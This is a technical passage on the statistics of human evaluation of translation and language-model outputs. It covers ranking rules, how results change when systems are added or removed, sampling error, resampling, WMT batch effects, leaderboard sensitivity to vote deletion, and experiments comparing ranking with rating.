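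Majority contests always satisfy independence, since the contest between A and B involves no other system. In the nine rankings, they give the order B, C, D, A, and removing a system does not change the order of the rest. But majorities can form a cycle, where X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, and then they give no order. In *Putting Human Assessments of Machine Translation Systems in Order*, Lopez (2012) found cycles in 16 of 25 ranking tasks from the WMT campaigns of 2010 and 2011. Eight of the nine tasks without cycles had only two to eight systems. Many pairs of systems were compared only a few times, so some of the cycles are probably noise.

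### Removing a system from the nine rankings

This table gives the order of the systems after each possible removal. The annotators' opinions of the remaining systems don't change.

| System removed | Order by reciprocal rank | Order by Borda score |
|---|---|---|
| None | A, C, B, D | B, C, A, D |
| A | B, C, D | B, C, D |
| B | C, A, D | C, A, D |
| C | B, A, D | B, A, D |
| D | A, B, C | B, then A and C tied |

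Removing D, which comes last under both rules, moves B ahead of C under reciprocal rank. Over the nine rankings, A's total rises from 5.25 to 5.67, B's from 4.50 to 5.50 and C's from 5.00 to 5.33. Every output ranked below D moves up one place. B and C were below D in the same two rankings, but B moves from second to first, gaining 0.5 points each time, while C moves from third to second, gaining 0.167.

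Under Borda, removing D takes away each system's wins over D. B and C each beat D seven times and A beat it four times, so B's total falls from 18 to 11, C's from 15 to 8, and A's from 12 to 8. A and C are now tied because C's three-point lead came entirely from its better record against D.

Reciprocal rank is less stable than Borda in this example. Under reciprocal rank, A wins when all four systems are included, but B wins if C is removed, and C wins if B is removed. Under Borda, B wins whenever it is included. The example favors Borda, though, because B beats every other system head to head. Borda's winner can also change when a losing system is removed. In the earlier case, where three annotators ranked P, Q, R and two ranked Q, R, P, Q won under Borda. If R is removed, P wins by three to two.

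### Adding a near-copy

Suppose D's developer also enters a slightly worse version, D′, and every annotator ranks it directly below D. These are the totals before and after D′ is added.

| System | Borda before | Borda after | Reciprocal rank before | Reciprocal rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 16 | 5.25 | 5.00 |
| B | 18 | 25 | 4.50 | 4.17 |
| C | 15 | 22 | 5.00 | 4.83 |
| D | 9 | 18 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
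| D′ | – | 9 | – | 2.55 |

Under Borda, D overtakes A when the copy of D is added. D gains nine points because it beats its copy in all nine rankings, while A gains only four. D is no better than it was, and five of the nine annotators preferred it to A both before and after the copy was added.

Reciprocal rank keeps the original four in the same order. First place is worth 1 and fourth place 0.25 however many outputs are ranked below, so D gains nothing from beating its copy. The others lose a little when D′ pushes them down. A drops from fourth to fifth in five rankings and loses only 0.25 points in total.

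This resistance has limits. With three such copies, D passes B under reciprocal rank, and with five, C passes A. A slightly better copy has a much larger effect. If A's developer releases an improved version that every annotator places directly above A, the old A loses all its first places and falls from first to last among the original four. Its reciprocal-rank score is 3.00, against 4.67 for C, 3.83 for B and 3.80 for D. Borda also puts the old A below D, with 12 points to D's 14.

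The Borda reversal happens only if annotators rank D above its copy, D′, in at least eight of the nine rankings. If they couldn't tell the two apart and each came out ahead half the time, D would average 13.5 points and stay behind A's 16. A copy that is slightly but reliably worse is therefore more of a problem than a perfect one.

Bradley-Terry gives the same order as Borda in both examples, because every pair is still compared nine times, and with equal numbers of comparisons the fitted order is the order of total wins. Removing D leaves A and C with equal strengths. Adding D′ lowers A's fitted chance of beating D from 59% to about 45%, although the results of their nine comparisons haven't changed. A single strength for A can't reproduce equal records against systems of different strength, so the comparisons between D and its copy D′ change the estimate for A.

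If annotators' choices followed the model, adding systems would not systematically shift the fitted strengths. To check this, an evaluator can refit the model, leaving out one system at a time. Large changes in the order of the remaining systems suggest either too little data or systems that a single strength doesn't describe well.

### Significance tests and benchmarks

The other systems can also affect whether a difference counts as statistically significant. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, examined a standard test that declares two methods different if their mean ranks are further apart than

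z × √(m(m + 1)/(6n)),

where m is the number of methods, n the number of rankings, and z a cut-off that allows for testing many pairs. Their rankings order algorithms by accuracy on different data sets, so each data set takes the place of an annotator.

In one constructed case, A and B each win on ten of twenty data sets, by the same margin. Compared alone, they show no difference, with a p-value of 1. Benavoli and colleagues then add three algorithms. On the ten data sets where B wins, all three rank between B and A, so B finishes four places ahead. On the ten where A wins, none ranks between them, so A finishes one place ahead. The mean ranks of A and B now differ by 1.5, which is above the threshold of 1.4, so the difference counts as significant.

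The mean-rank test can also miss a real difference. In a second case, a sign test, which only counts how often each method wins, would have a 94% chance of detecting that B is better than A. With three much stronger algorithms in the pool, the mean-rank test has a 4.6% chance. The added algorithms take the top three places and hardly ever rank between A and B, so the gap between the mean ranks of A and B stays about the same while the threshold for significance more than doubles.

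The problem also appears with real algorithms. Benavoli and colleagues compared seven classifiers on 54 data sets. The difference between two of them, naive Bayes and a variant called hidden naive Bayes, was significant in seven of the ten possible pools of four classifiers that included both, nine of the ten pools of five, and three of the five pools of six.

They also warn that researchers can exaggerate a new method's lead by entering weaker variants of it. The variants rank between the new method and an older rival when the new method wins, but below both when it loses. They recommend testing each pair on its own, with either the sign test or the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also uses the sizes of the differences. An evaluator who has only annotators' rankings doesn't know these sizes and so can use only the sign test, which needs more data.

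Zhang and Hardt measured how much adding other models can change the order of the leading models in eleven benchmarks that rank by win rate. They ranked the top 20% of models among themselves, then searched the other 80% for the models that would change that order most if added. In more than half of the benchmarks, at least one leading model moved at least half the greatest possible distance.

That is less serious than it sounds. Seven of the eleven benchmarks come from HEIM, a comparison of 26 image generators, so the top 20% is about five models and half the distance is two places. Three more come from HELM, which covers 67 language models, so the top 20% is about thirteen models and half the distance is about six places. Zhang and Hardt also chose the added models to disrupt the rankings as much as possible. Their results show how much rankings can change, or how much someone could deliberately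 change them, but are a poor guide to the effect of the next few ordinary entrants.

They found larger shifts where tasks disagreed more about the models, with a correlation of 0.61. This makes sense, because if every task gave the same ranking, adding a model could not reverse the order of two others. Disagreement between annotators should have the same effect. Three of the HEIM benchmarks use human judgements, but this analysis treats tasks as the voters, so the results provide little evidence about disagreement between individual annotators.

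### Uneven comparison sets

So far every annotator has ranked every system. In the early WMT campaigns an annotator saw five outputs from a pool of up to 26, so two systems in the same campaign could face different opponents. Lopez gives an example in which A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats D. B meets A three times and C and D once each, so it wins two of five comparisons. C meets A and B once each and D twice, so it wins two of four. C therefore ranks above B by share of wins, although B always beats C.

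The human reference translation nearly always won its comparisons, so Bojar and colleagues checked whether systems compared with it more often had lower scores. The correlation was −0.433 for English to German, but +0.341 for Spanish to English and only −0.107 over all eight language pairs.

The bias is certain in principle but must have been small. The reference appeared in roughly 19% to 26% of an English-to-German system's rankings. In those rankings it was one of the system's four opponents, so it accounted for about 5% to 6.5% of the system's comparisons. For a system that would otherwise score 60%, moving from one end of that range to the other changes the score by about one percentage point. The systems' scores ran from below 30% to above 70%, so most of the correlation of −0.433 is probably coincidence.

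A system can still score lower than one it beat in direct comparisons. CU-Tecto beat CU-Bojar in 37 of the 81 rankings that contained both, lost in 29 and tied in 15, yet its official score was 60.1% against CU-Bojar's 65.6%. Bojar and colleagues say they can't tell whether CU-Tecto was unlucky in its other opponents and sentences or whether 81 rankings were too few to be reliable.

The choice of which systems to compare may also be less random than the organisers intended. In the English-to-Czech task, systems that annotators judged more often tended to have lower scores (correlation −0.558). Annotators could skip a task after seeing it, and Bojar and colleagues suggest that some preferred sets with one obviously bad translation because these were easier to rank. The pattern was much weaker in most other languages, and they don't claim to have explained it.

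### Balanced sets, fixed opponents and fitted models

*Findings of the 2012 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Koehn and colleagues, 2012) explains that the WMT organisers kept random sets of five and relied on large samples to even out the opponents each system faced. In that year's Spanish-to-English task, each of the 12 systems had between 1,527 and 1,775 comparisons, or about 150 per rival on average. With that many comparisons, chance differences in opponents should matter little.

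An evaluator with a smaller budget can choose the sets so that every pair of systems appears together equally often. With 11 systems in sets of five, 11 suitable sets are enough for each pair to appear together exactly twice. The evaluator should also spread prompts and annotators evenly over the pairs, because Lopez objects that win shares combine judgments of different sentences, by different annotators and against different opponents. Balance makes the scores fair within one study, but they still depend on which systems took part, as the nine perfectly balanced rankings show.

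An evaluator can include the same few reference systems, or anchors, every time and score each other system only by its results against them. Adding or removing a system that isn't an anchor can't change any other system's score, provided the annotators' choices stay the same. But the scores depend on which anchors are chosen. If B is the only anchor in the nine rankings, A scores 4/9 and C scores 3/9. If D is the only anchor, A scores 4/9 and C scores 7/9. Several anchors of different strengths are safer than one. An anchor that nearly always wins, as the human references did, hardly separates the other systems.

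Fitted models such as Bradley-Terry correct for uneven opponents without anchors, but their scores still depend on which systems are in the pool. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* describes how Bradley-Terry rankings change when one model and all its votes are removed. On about 57,000 Chatbot Arena votes covering 64 models, removing the most influential model changed the positions of 28 others, by up to 10 places. On MT-Bench, a smaller set of human judgements, removing the most influential model eliminated 30% of the comparisons but did not change any other model's position.

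In the Arena result, the rank correlation with the original order fell by 0.03, so only about 1.5% of pairs changed order. Many models on such a leaderboard have almost equal strengths, so a small change in the fit can move a model several places. Removing a model also removes its votes, about 6% of the total here, so some of the movement may come from having less data.

### Discounting near-copies

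Near-copies were already common in the WMT campaigns because many groups built their systems on the same translation software, Moses. In preliminary results for 2011, Bojar and colleagues noticed four Moses-like systems that scored above CU-Tecto when ties counted as wins and below it when only outright wins counted. Ignoring ties, as they recommended, removes that advantage, but it wouldn't have stopped D from benefiting from D′, because D won every comparison with its copy outright.

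A simple correction treats a family of systems as one opponent. The evaluator averages each system's win share over families and leaves out contests within its own family. A then scores 4/9 against each of B, C and the two versions of D combined, for an average of 0.444. D scores 5/9 against A and 2/9 against each of B and C, for an average of 0.333. Both averages are the same as before D′ was added.

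Some voting methods handle copies automatically. In ranked pairs, which Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, the evaluator accepts majority results from the most to the least decisive and skips any that would form a cycle with those already accepted. Adding D′ gives B, C, D, D′, A, which keeps the original four in their majority order. This protection is guaranteed only for exact clones, meaning systems that every annotator ranks next to each other. Two versions of a language model may be nearly identical on most prompts but very different on a few, so annotators will sometimes rank another system between them.

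Deciding which systems belong to a family is therefore a judgement call. An evaluator should make it before seeing the results, because grouping systems afterwards also lets the evaluator influence which one wins.

### Are direct ratings immune?

If an evaluator averages plain ratings, adding system C can't change the order of systems A and B, because neither average contains a rating of C. This is an advantage over methods based on rankings. But if the evaluator standardises each annotator's ratings, adding C can change the order of A and B.

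Suppose one annotator gives X 70 and Y 60, and another gives X 60 and Y 66. Standardising each annotator's ratings makes the two gaps the same size, so X and Y tie. If the evaluator then adds Z, which the first annotator rates 0 and the second rates 63, the first annotator's ratings become much more spread out, and their gap in favour of X shrinks to 0.32 standard deviations. The second annotator's gap in favour of Y is 2.45, so Y wins. If the annotators had rated Z 65 and 0 instead, X would have won. The evaluator can avoid this by estimating each annotator's mean and standard deviation from a common set of outputs that stays the same whichever systems are compared.

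Adding or removing a system can also change how annotators judge the others. An annotator may give a mediocre translation 70 after reading three terrible ones, but 50 after reading three excellent ones. Showing one output at a time doesn't fully prevent this, because annotators remember earlier outputs. Formats such as Contrastive ESA show several translations on one screen, which makes comparison unavoidable, and experiments are needed to measure how much this changes the ratings. Rankings can be affected too. An annotator could prefer A to B when only those two are shown, but B to A when C is also shown, and then even a majority vote between A and B would depend on C.

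Mixing the outputs at random means that each system's outputs appear alongside others of similar quality on average, which keeps comparisons within a study fair. It doesn't do the same for comparisons between studies, because in a second study with weaker systems, every output would appear alongside weaker outputs than in the first.

### Comparing scores from two studies

A reciprocal-rank score of 0.58 in one study usually can't be compared with a score of 0.52 in another. The scores are comparable only if both studies ranked the new systems against the same competing systems, in sets of the same size and with the same rule for ties. The prompts and annotators must also be the same or come from the same populations. Mean ranks, Borda scores and win rates need the same conditions, although dividing by the number of competing systems removes the effect of set size.

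Fitted strengths from two studies can be compared only if the studies share at least one system, called an anchor. Each study's zero point is arbitrary, so two systems with a strength of 0.5 in different studies aren't necessarily equally good. But a system 0.5 above the anchor in one study may be comparable with a system 0.5 above the same anchor in the other. Two or more anchors make it possible to check whether the scales match. If two anchors are 0.8 apart in the first study and 0.3 apart in the second, the scales don't match, perhaps because the second group of annotators chose more randomly, which pulled all the strengths closer together. When the raw judgements are available, fitting one model to both studies is better than comparing published scores, but the same check still applies.

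Plain average ratings are the easiest scores to compare across studies because the studies don't need to include the same competing systems. They do need the same scale and instructions, similar annotators and prompts, and similar outputs shown alongside the ones being rated. An evaluator can test whether the ratings are comparable by including some outputs from the first study in the second and checking whether they get the same ratings.

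## How many judgements a stable score needs

Two studies of the same systems will produce different scores if they use different prompts or annotators. Sampling error is the typical size of these chance differences. It shrinks as evaluators collect more judgements, but the number they need depends on the scoring rule, how close the systems are in quality, and how the judgements are spread across prompts and annotators.

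### Standard errors of rank-based scores

The usual measure of sampling error is the standard error. For an average over n independent rankings, it is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the points a system earns in a single ranking.

If annotators ranked m outputs at random, a system would be equally likely to get each rank from 1 to m, and the variance of its rank would be (m² − 1)/12. With four outputs, this is 1.25, so the standard deviation is 1.118. For reciprocal rank, the mean squared score is (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16)/4 = 0.356. Subtracting the square of the mean, 0.521² = 0.271, leaves a variance of 0.085 and a standard deviation of 0.291. One hundred independent rankings therefore give a standard error of 0.112 for mean rank and 0.029 for mean reciprocal rank.

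Reciprocal rank has the smaller standard error because it runs only from 0.25 to 1, while mean rank runs from 1 to 4. The two are about equally precise relative to their ranges, since each standard error is a little under 4% of its range.

Real systems can vary more or less than this. In the nine rankings, A's ranks have a standard deviation of 1.58, because it always came first or last. B came second every time, so its estimated standard error is zero, but one additional annotator ranking it first would make the estimate positive.

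To compare two systems, an evaluator should take the difference between their points in each ranking and calculate the standard error of the average difference. The two scores are not independent, because the systems compete for the same places. A leads C by 0.028 on reciprocal rank, with a standard error of 0.22. That lead would need roughly 2,000 rankings in the same proportions to reach 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level. B leads C by 0.333 on mean rank, with a standard error of 0.333, and would need about 30.

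### Which rule needs fewer rankings

That contrast comes from these particular rankings, and other data can reverse it. Suppose a system has a quarter of its outputs in each of the four places, and then 5% of all its outputs move up one place. Its mean rank improves by 0.05 whichever place they move from. Its reciprocal-rank score rises by 0.025 if they move from second to first, but by only 0.004 if they move from fourth to third.

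The number of rankings needed to detect a change is proportional to (s/change)². This table gives the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the system and the random average, at the 5% significance level.

| Five points move from | Mean rank | Reciprocal rank | Reciprocal rank relative to mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second to first | 3,900 | 1,100 | 27% |
| Third to second | 3,900 | 9,600 | 2.4 times |
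| Fourth to third | 3,900 | 38,300 | 9.8 times |

The calculation assumes independent rankings and normally distributed averages, and it uses the standard deviations for random ranking. The improvement changes these by at most about 6%. With the exact standard deviations, reciprocal rank needs 28% as many rankings in the first case and 10.4 times as many in the last.

Neither rule is more stable in general. Reciprocal rank gives more points to changes at the top, so it needs fewer rankings to detect them but far more to detect changes at the bottom. The evaluator should decide which changes matter before working out how many rankings to collect.

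### Several rankings from one person

One person's rankings usually aren't independent, because tastes persist. An annotator who likes short answers will keep favouring a system that writes them, so their twentieth ranking adds less information than someone else's first.

Suppose each annotator ranks k sets of outputs, and ρ is the correlation between the points that a system gets from the same annotator in two of these rankings. The variance of the system's average is then 1 + (k − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent rankings. With ten annotators, 20 rankings each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so the 200 rankings are worth about 69 independent ones. The standard error of mean rank, if places are otherwise random, is 0.135 instead of 0.079. Giving the same ten people more prompts would reduce the error, but their rankings can never be worth more than 100 independent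 ones. Ignoring the correlation also makes false positives more common, as Steen and Markert confirm with simulations.

Rankings of the same prompt are also correlated, because a system that misunderstands a prompt will probably come last whoever ranks the outputs. Let v be the variance of a system's points between prompts and w the variance between annotators on the same prompt. If N rankings cover N/k prompts, with k different annotators on each, the variance of the system's score is (k × v + w)/N. For a fixed N, this is smallest when k = 1. If v and w are equal, collecting three rankings per prompt gives twice the variance of collecting one ranking per prompt on three times as many prompts.

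Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, reach the same recommendation from real data. They had professional translators mark errors in translations from 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems, with three translators judging every output. They then used the nearly 140,000 segment ratings to simulate many smaller studies. They recommend one rating per output, an equal workload for each annotator, and giving one annotator all the systems' outputs for a given source text. Asking for complete rankings meets the last condition automatically. With only one judgement per prompt, though, you can't measure how far annotators agree, so it makes sense to have a second annotator repeat a small share of the judgements.

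Majority votes are also an inefficient way to reduce noise. *Dynamic Human Evaluation for Relative Model Comparisons* (Thorleiksdóttir, Renggli and colleagues, 2021) simulated pairwise comparisons that continued until one system was ahead with a nominal confidence of 99.9%. With one random annotator per prompt, this took 338 judgements on average when the better system won about 61% of comparisons, 1,440 when it won about 56%, and 4,491 when it won about 53%. Having seven people judge each prompt and keeping only the majority's choice took 2.5 to 3 times as many judgements. The 99.9% isn't guaranteed, because the simulation repeatedly checked a bound that is valid only when the number of judgements is fixed in advance.

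In the same simulation, having one annotator judge every prompt worked about as well as using a new annotator for each prompt. But the simulated annotators differed only in how well they recognised the better output, and had no personal preference for either system. The result therefore isn't evidence that real annotators' repeated judgements are independent.

### Resampling by prompt and by annotator

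An evaluator rarely knows the variances and correlations in these formulas. Resampling uses the data themselves instead, and it works for fitted strengths as well as averages.

To see how much the scores depend on the prompts, the evaluator draws as many prompts as the study had, at random and with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. Each time a prompt is drawn, all its rankings are included. The evaluator recalculates the scores, repeats the draw a thousand times or more, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of each system's scores. Drawing annotators in the same way, each with all their rankings, shows how much the scores depend on who judged. To allow for both, the evaluator can draw prompts and annotators separately in each round, then weight each ranking by the number of times its prompt was drawn multiplied by the number of times its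 annotator was drawn. This tends to make the intervals slightly too wide.

Resampling annotators works badly when there are very few of them. Three annotators allow only ten different samples, and three of those consist of one person's rankings repeated three times.

### A range of ranks

A leaderboard with one rank per model does not show these uncertainties. In *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024) instead give each model a rank-set, the range of ranks it could plausibly hold. Its best possible rank is 1 plus the number of models that are reliably better, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number that are reliably worse.

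With the nine rankings, no difference in mean rank is significant after correcting for six pairwise tests, so every system's rank-set is 1–4. With 90 rankings in the same proportions, B would be reliably better than the other three systems and C reliably better than D, but A could not be reliably separated from C or D. The rank-sets would be 1 for B, 2–3 for C, 2–4 for A and 3–4 for D. An evaluator could then report C's mean rank of 2.33 with its interval and a possible rank of 2 or 3.

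Chatzi and colleagues designed their method to combine a few human comparisons with many by a language model, but the definition also applies when all the judgements are human. With enough data, their method guarantees that all the rank-sets contain the true ranks at the same time with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If each of 12 systems had a separate 95% interval instead, the chance that at least one interval is wrong could be as high as 60%.

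### Split halves and Kendall's tau

Other measures describe the stability of the whole ranking in one number. For split-half reliability, the evaluator divides the judgements at random into two halves, scores every system in each half, and correlates the two sets of scores, usually repeating this with many random splits. Dividing the annotators tests stability across people, and dividing the prompts tests stability across prompts. Each set of scores uses only half the data, so the correlation understates the reliability of the full study.

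Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. It equals the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. With eight systems there are 28 pairs, so each reversed pair lowers tau by 0.071.

Riley and colleagues found that the average tau between two English–Chinese translators' rankings of the systems was 0.29 on a single document and 0.85 over all the documents they shared. For English–German, the figures were 0.40 and 0.69.

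These correlations can look high because some pairs of systems are easy to tell apart. Riley and colleagues found that such pairs dominated Kendall's tau, so they used a stricter measure, stable ranking probability. This is the proportion of repeated studies that agree with the first study on the direction of every difference it found significant. But a study too small to find any significant difference gets a perfect score.

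### Stability checks on video ratings

In *PhyGround*, Lin, Akbari and colleagues (2026) applied several of these checks to one data set. They had 459 people rate videos that eight generators made from 250 prompts. Each person rated about 13 videos from 1 to 5 for how well the videos matched the prompts and obeyed physical laws. Lin and colleagues then excluded people whose answers looked careless, which left 352 people.

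They split these annotators into halves 100 times. The average Spearman rank correlation between the two halves' overall scores was 0.93, and the average tau was 0.83, which corresponds to between two and three reversed pairs out of 28.

The generators' scores are unevenly spaced, however. The top two scored 3.282 and 3.280, the third 3.10, the fourth 2.90, and the last four between 2.56 and 2.70. If each half ordered the top two and the last four randomly within their groups, but both halves agreed on everything else, the expected correlation would still be 0.87 and the expected tau 0.75. The high correlations are therefore weak evidence for the order within the top two or within the last four.

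The intervals support the same reading. The prompt-resampling intervals overlap for the top two generators and for every pair among the last four, although Lin and colleagues describe the intervals as mostly non-overlapping between neighbouring generators. Overlap alone doesn't prove that two generators are tied, since an interval for their difference on shared prompts could be narrower. But a lead of 0.002 is negligible when each score's interval is almost 0.2 wide. The annotator intervals come from resampling the scores within each video instead of resampling whole people, so they don't account for one person's tastes across videos.

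Lin and colleagues also shrank the pool of annotators and measured how far the generators' scores moved from those of the full pool.

| Annotators kept | Typical change in score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.294 |
| 20 | 0.204 |
| 50 | 0.123 |
| 100 | 0.079 |
| 70% of the pool | 0.033 |

The last figure understates the error because the full pool includes all the smaller pool's annotators, so some of the two pools' errors cancel. Adjusted for this overlap, all five figures closely fit 0.94/√n, which gives the full pool of 352 a standard error of about 0.05.

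Removing the 23% of annotators who failed the quality checks changed scores by 0.059, nearly twice as much as removing 30% at random. An evaluator should therefore set the rules for excluding annotators before seeing the scores.

Replacing each video's mean rating with its median left the ranking of generators unchanged and moved no score by more than about 0.02. This is a weak test, because the median of two ratings is the same as their mean, and at least 590 of the 2,000 videos had no more than two annotators. Giving all 13 physical laws equal weight, however, swapped the top two generators.

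### Uneven batches at WMT

Collecting more judgements won't make a comparison fair if annotators see different mixtures of systems. Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, studied WMT's translation rankings from 2018 to 2020, when annotators rated sentences from 0 to 100 in batches. WMT standardised the ratings per annotator, or per batch in some data. In one format, annotators rated separate sentences, and almost every batch included all the systems. In a newer format, they rated the sentences of whole documents, each translated by one system, so a batch often couldn't include every system.

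Since standardised scores depend on the rest of the batch, Knowles tested how much the mixture mattered by recalculating the rankings without the ratings of human translations. The order of the remaining systems changed in 4 of 21 rankings under the separate-sentence format and in 18 of 25 under the document format. The groups that WMT had separated by significance tests changed in 1 of the 21 separate-sentence rankings and 12 of the 25 document rankings.

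These counts include trivial swaps between close systems, and removing ratings also leaves less data. So Knowles also tried keeping all the ratings but dividing the ones given to human translations by numbers from 1.25 to 10. In the 2020 English–German ranking, the systems AFRL and PROMT_NMT did not originally differ significantly. AFRL came out significantly better after dividing by 1.25 or 1.5, and PROMT_NMT came out significantly better after dividing by 2, although neither system's raw ratings had changed. Knowles picked this case because it was dramatic.

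The documents were another source of error. In the 2019 English–Lithuanian data, some documents were easy for most systems and others hard, and annotators hadn't judged every system on every document. One system could therefore score higher than a similar one by having easier documents. Knowles suggests having annotators rate all systems on the same documents. More independent batches would also reduce chance imbalances, but adding sentences to the same few documents would help much less.

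### Removing the most influential votes

Worst-case removal measures how few judgements someone could delete to change the result if they chose which ones, whereas sampling error describes what happens when chance selects the judgements. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured worst-case removal for Bradley-Terry leaderboards in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*. Their method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, deletes the votes that contribute most, and refits the leaderboard to check whether the order changed.

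On Chatbot Arena, deleting 2 of 57,477 human votes was enough to swap the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In both deleted votes, the second-ranked version had lost to a model ranked below fortieth. Such upsets strongly affect Bradley-Terry scores because they have a very low probability under the fitted model. On MT-bench, replacing GPT-4 with Claude-v1 at the top required deleting 92 of 3,355 votes.

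Being able to erase a lead by deleting a small percentage of the votes is less alarming than it sounds. Suppose two systems have met 10,000 times and one has won 5,100. Its lead of 200 wins equals two standard errors, but deleting 200 of its wins, or 2% of the votes, would erase it. With a million votes, an equally significant lead would be 2,000 wins, and deleting that many of the leader's wins would remove only 0.2% of the votes. Deleting 200 of the original 10,000 votes at random, rather than only the leader's wins, would reduce the lead only to about 196.

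A lead that two votes can reverse is almost certainly much smaller than its standard error, so the top two models on Chatbot Arena were practically tied. Rank-sets would probably have shown this without a search for influential votes. But Huang and colleagues also found arenas where a ranking based on confidence intervals had a single leader, and deleting a small number of votes was enough to end that status.

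*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* compares targeted changes with random ones on the same Arena data. Thirty random changes hardly affected the order of the 64 models. Reversing 30 targeted votes lowered Kendall's tau to about 0.985, which means only about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models changed order. A stricter test required two neighbouring models to swap places and end up with separate confidence intervals. On average, this took 13 times as many changes as a simple swap. Between 22nd and 23rd place on Chatbot Arena, it took 19 deletions instead of 2.

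The minimum number of deletions is uncertain because no method can try every combination of votes. The framework needed 5 deletions to change Chatbot Arena's leader, while Huang and colleagues needed 2. On an arena for web development, the framework needed 179 and they needed 18. Any successful set of deletions gives an upper bound on the true minimum, but a failed search doesn't prove that a ranking is robust.

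Huang and colleagues think MT-bench is more robust because it uses expert annotators and carefully written questions. They may be right, but MT-bench also compares only six models, and they found that sensitivity depends on the gaps between scores. To separate these explanations, researchers would need experts and ordinary visitors to judge the same models on the same prompts.

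## Experiments that compare ranking with direct rating

The choice between ranking and rating outputs depends on how noisy annotators' judgements are in each format, which can only be determined by experiment. Several research groups have collected both rankings and ratings of the same material and compared the results.

### What counts as better

Researchers have judged the formats by four different standards:

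- Agreement is how far different annotators judge the same outputs alike.
- Repeatability is how closely a second run of the study would reproduce the system scores.
- Time is how long annotators need to reach a given level of repeatability.
- An outside criterion is something measured independently, such as the minutes an editor needs to repair a translation.

Researchers can check whether judgements are right only by comparing them with an outside criterion. Annotators who always preferred the longer output would work fast and agree perfectly with each other, and their scores would repeat exactly. Nearly all the experiments below lack such a criterion, so they show how consistent each format is but not how accurate.

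Agreement figures from different formats are often not comparable. A common measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when agreement is at the level expected by chance. Suppose one annotator rates three summaries 7, 6 and 5, and a stricter one rates them 5, 4 and 3. Alpha for their rankings is 1, because they put the summaries in the same order. Alpha for their ratings is 0 if disagreement is measured as the squared difference between two ratings.

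Ratings can also show higher agreement than rankings. Suppose two annotators each judge two summaries of a simple article and two of a difficult one. The first rates the simple pair 6 and 7 and the difficult pair 1 and 2, while the second rates them 7 and 6, then 2 and 1. They disagree about which summary of each article is better, so alpha for their rankings is −0.75. Alpha for their ratings is 0.93, because both gave the difficult article's summaries much lower scores.

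The repeatability of system scores is easier to compare across formats. If every annotator judges every system equally often, strict annotators and difficult articles affect all systems alike.

### Coherence and repetition in summaries

Steen and Markert compared ranking with direct rating on 100 news articles, each with one reference summary and four summaries from different summarisation systems. Annotators judged either how coherent or how repetitive the summaries were. For each quality, annotators in one study rated the summaries from 1 to 7, and those in another ranked each article's five summaries without ties.

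Each study had 60 annotators, all native English speakers from a crowdsourcing website. Steen and Markert divided the articles into 20 blocks of five and gave each block to three people, who judged all 25 summaries in it, for a total of 1,500 judgements per study. To measure split-half reliability, they compared halves that had no annotators or articles in common.

| Quality | Format | Alpha | Split-half reliability |
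|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Rating | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| Coherence | Ranking | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| Repetition | Rating | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| Repetition | Ranking | 0.18 | 0.91 |

Ranking had higher split-half reliability than rating for coherence and lower for repetition. The differences were small, but they affect how many judgements a study needs. By the standard formula for how reliability grows with more data, ranking would need about half as many judgements as rating to measure coherence equally well, and nearly twice as many to measure repetition. These figures are rough, because rounding alone could put the coherence ratio anywhere between a third and 70%.

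The reversal probably occurred because most summaries had no repetition. More than half of the repetition ratings were 7, the top score. If three of five summaries are free of repetition, annotators can rate each one 7 and agree exactly. Annotators who must rank the summaries without ties have to put those three in some order, so three of the ten pairwise results are arbitrary. Steen and Markert offer this explanation as speculation, but some annotators told them that the summaries were hard to rank for this reason. A version of the study that allowed ties would have tested the explanation.

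Ranking and rating put the systems in nearly the same order. The order was identical for repetition. For coherence, only the reference summaries and one system swapped places, and the difference between those two was not significant in either format. Ratings did distinguish one more pair of systems on repetition than rankings did.

Steen and Markert also recorded working time. They drew random samples of between 2 and 19 blocks and checked how closely each sample's system scores matched those from all 20. For coherence, ranking came closer than rating in the same working time. For repetition, ranking was less efficient in small samples but caught up in larger ones, because ranking five summaries took less work than rating them. The test compares each format with its own full results, so it measures how quickly the scores become stable, not whether they are correct.

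### False positives and repeated judgements

Steen and Markert used the same data to simulate how often a study would find a difference between equally good systems. They fitted the ratings with a statistical model that let annotators differ both in strictness and in which systems they liked. They then set the true differences between systems to zero, generated artificial ratings from the model and applied standard significance tests. A test at the 5% level should report a difference in 5% of such trials.

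The tests do not account for the correlation between one annotator's judgements. With 100 articles, three judgements per summary and three annotators in total, they reported a difference in about 40% of trials. With 60 annotators, the rate was still about 8%. It fell to 5% only when each annotator judged a single article and the researchers averaged the judgements of each article.

The simulations used only ratings because the model can't generate rankings. Rankings would probably have much the same problem, because the false positives come from annotators' tastes for particular systems, which affect rankings too. Steen and Markert recommend either using a model that allows for differences between annotators or averaging all the judgements in a block into one independent result. Only 26 of the 95 earlier studies they surveyed fully described how the work was divided, so it is hard to check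 whether the rest had this problem.

Their results also support the advice of Riley and colleagues to collect only one judgement per output. For a fixed number of judgements, they compared samples in which three annotators judged the same articles with samples in which every annotator judged different ones. Using different articles gave system scores at least as close to the full results, and usually closer, for both formats and both qualities. In simulations with ratings, using different articles also made real differences easier to detect, especially in small studies.

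### Factual consistency, where the advice reverses

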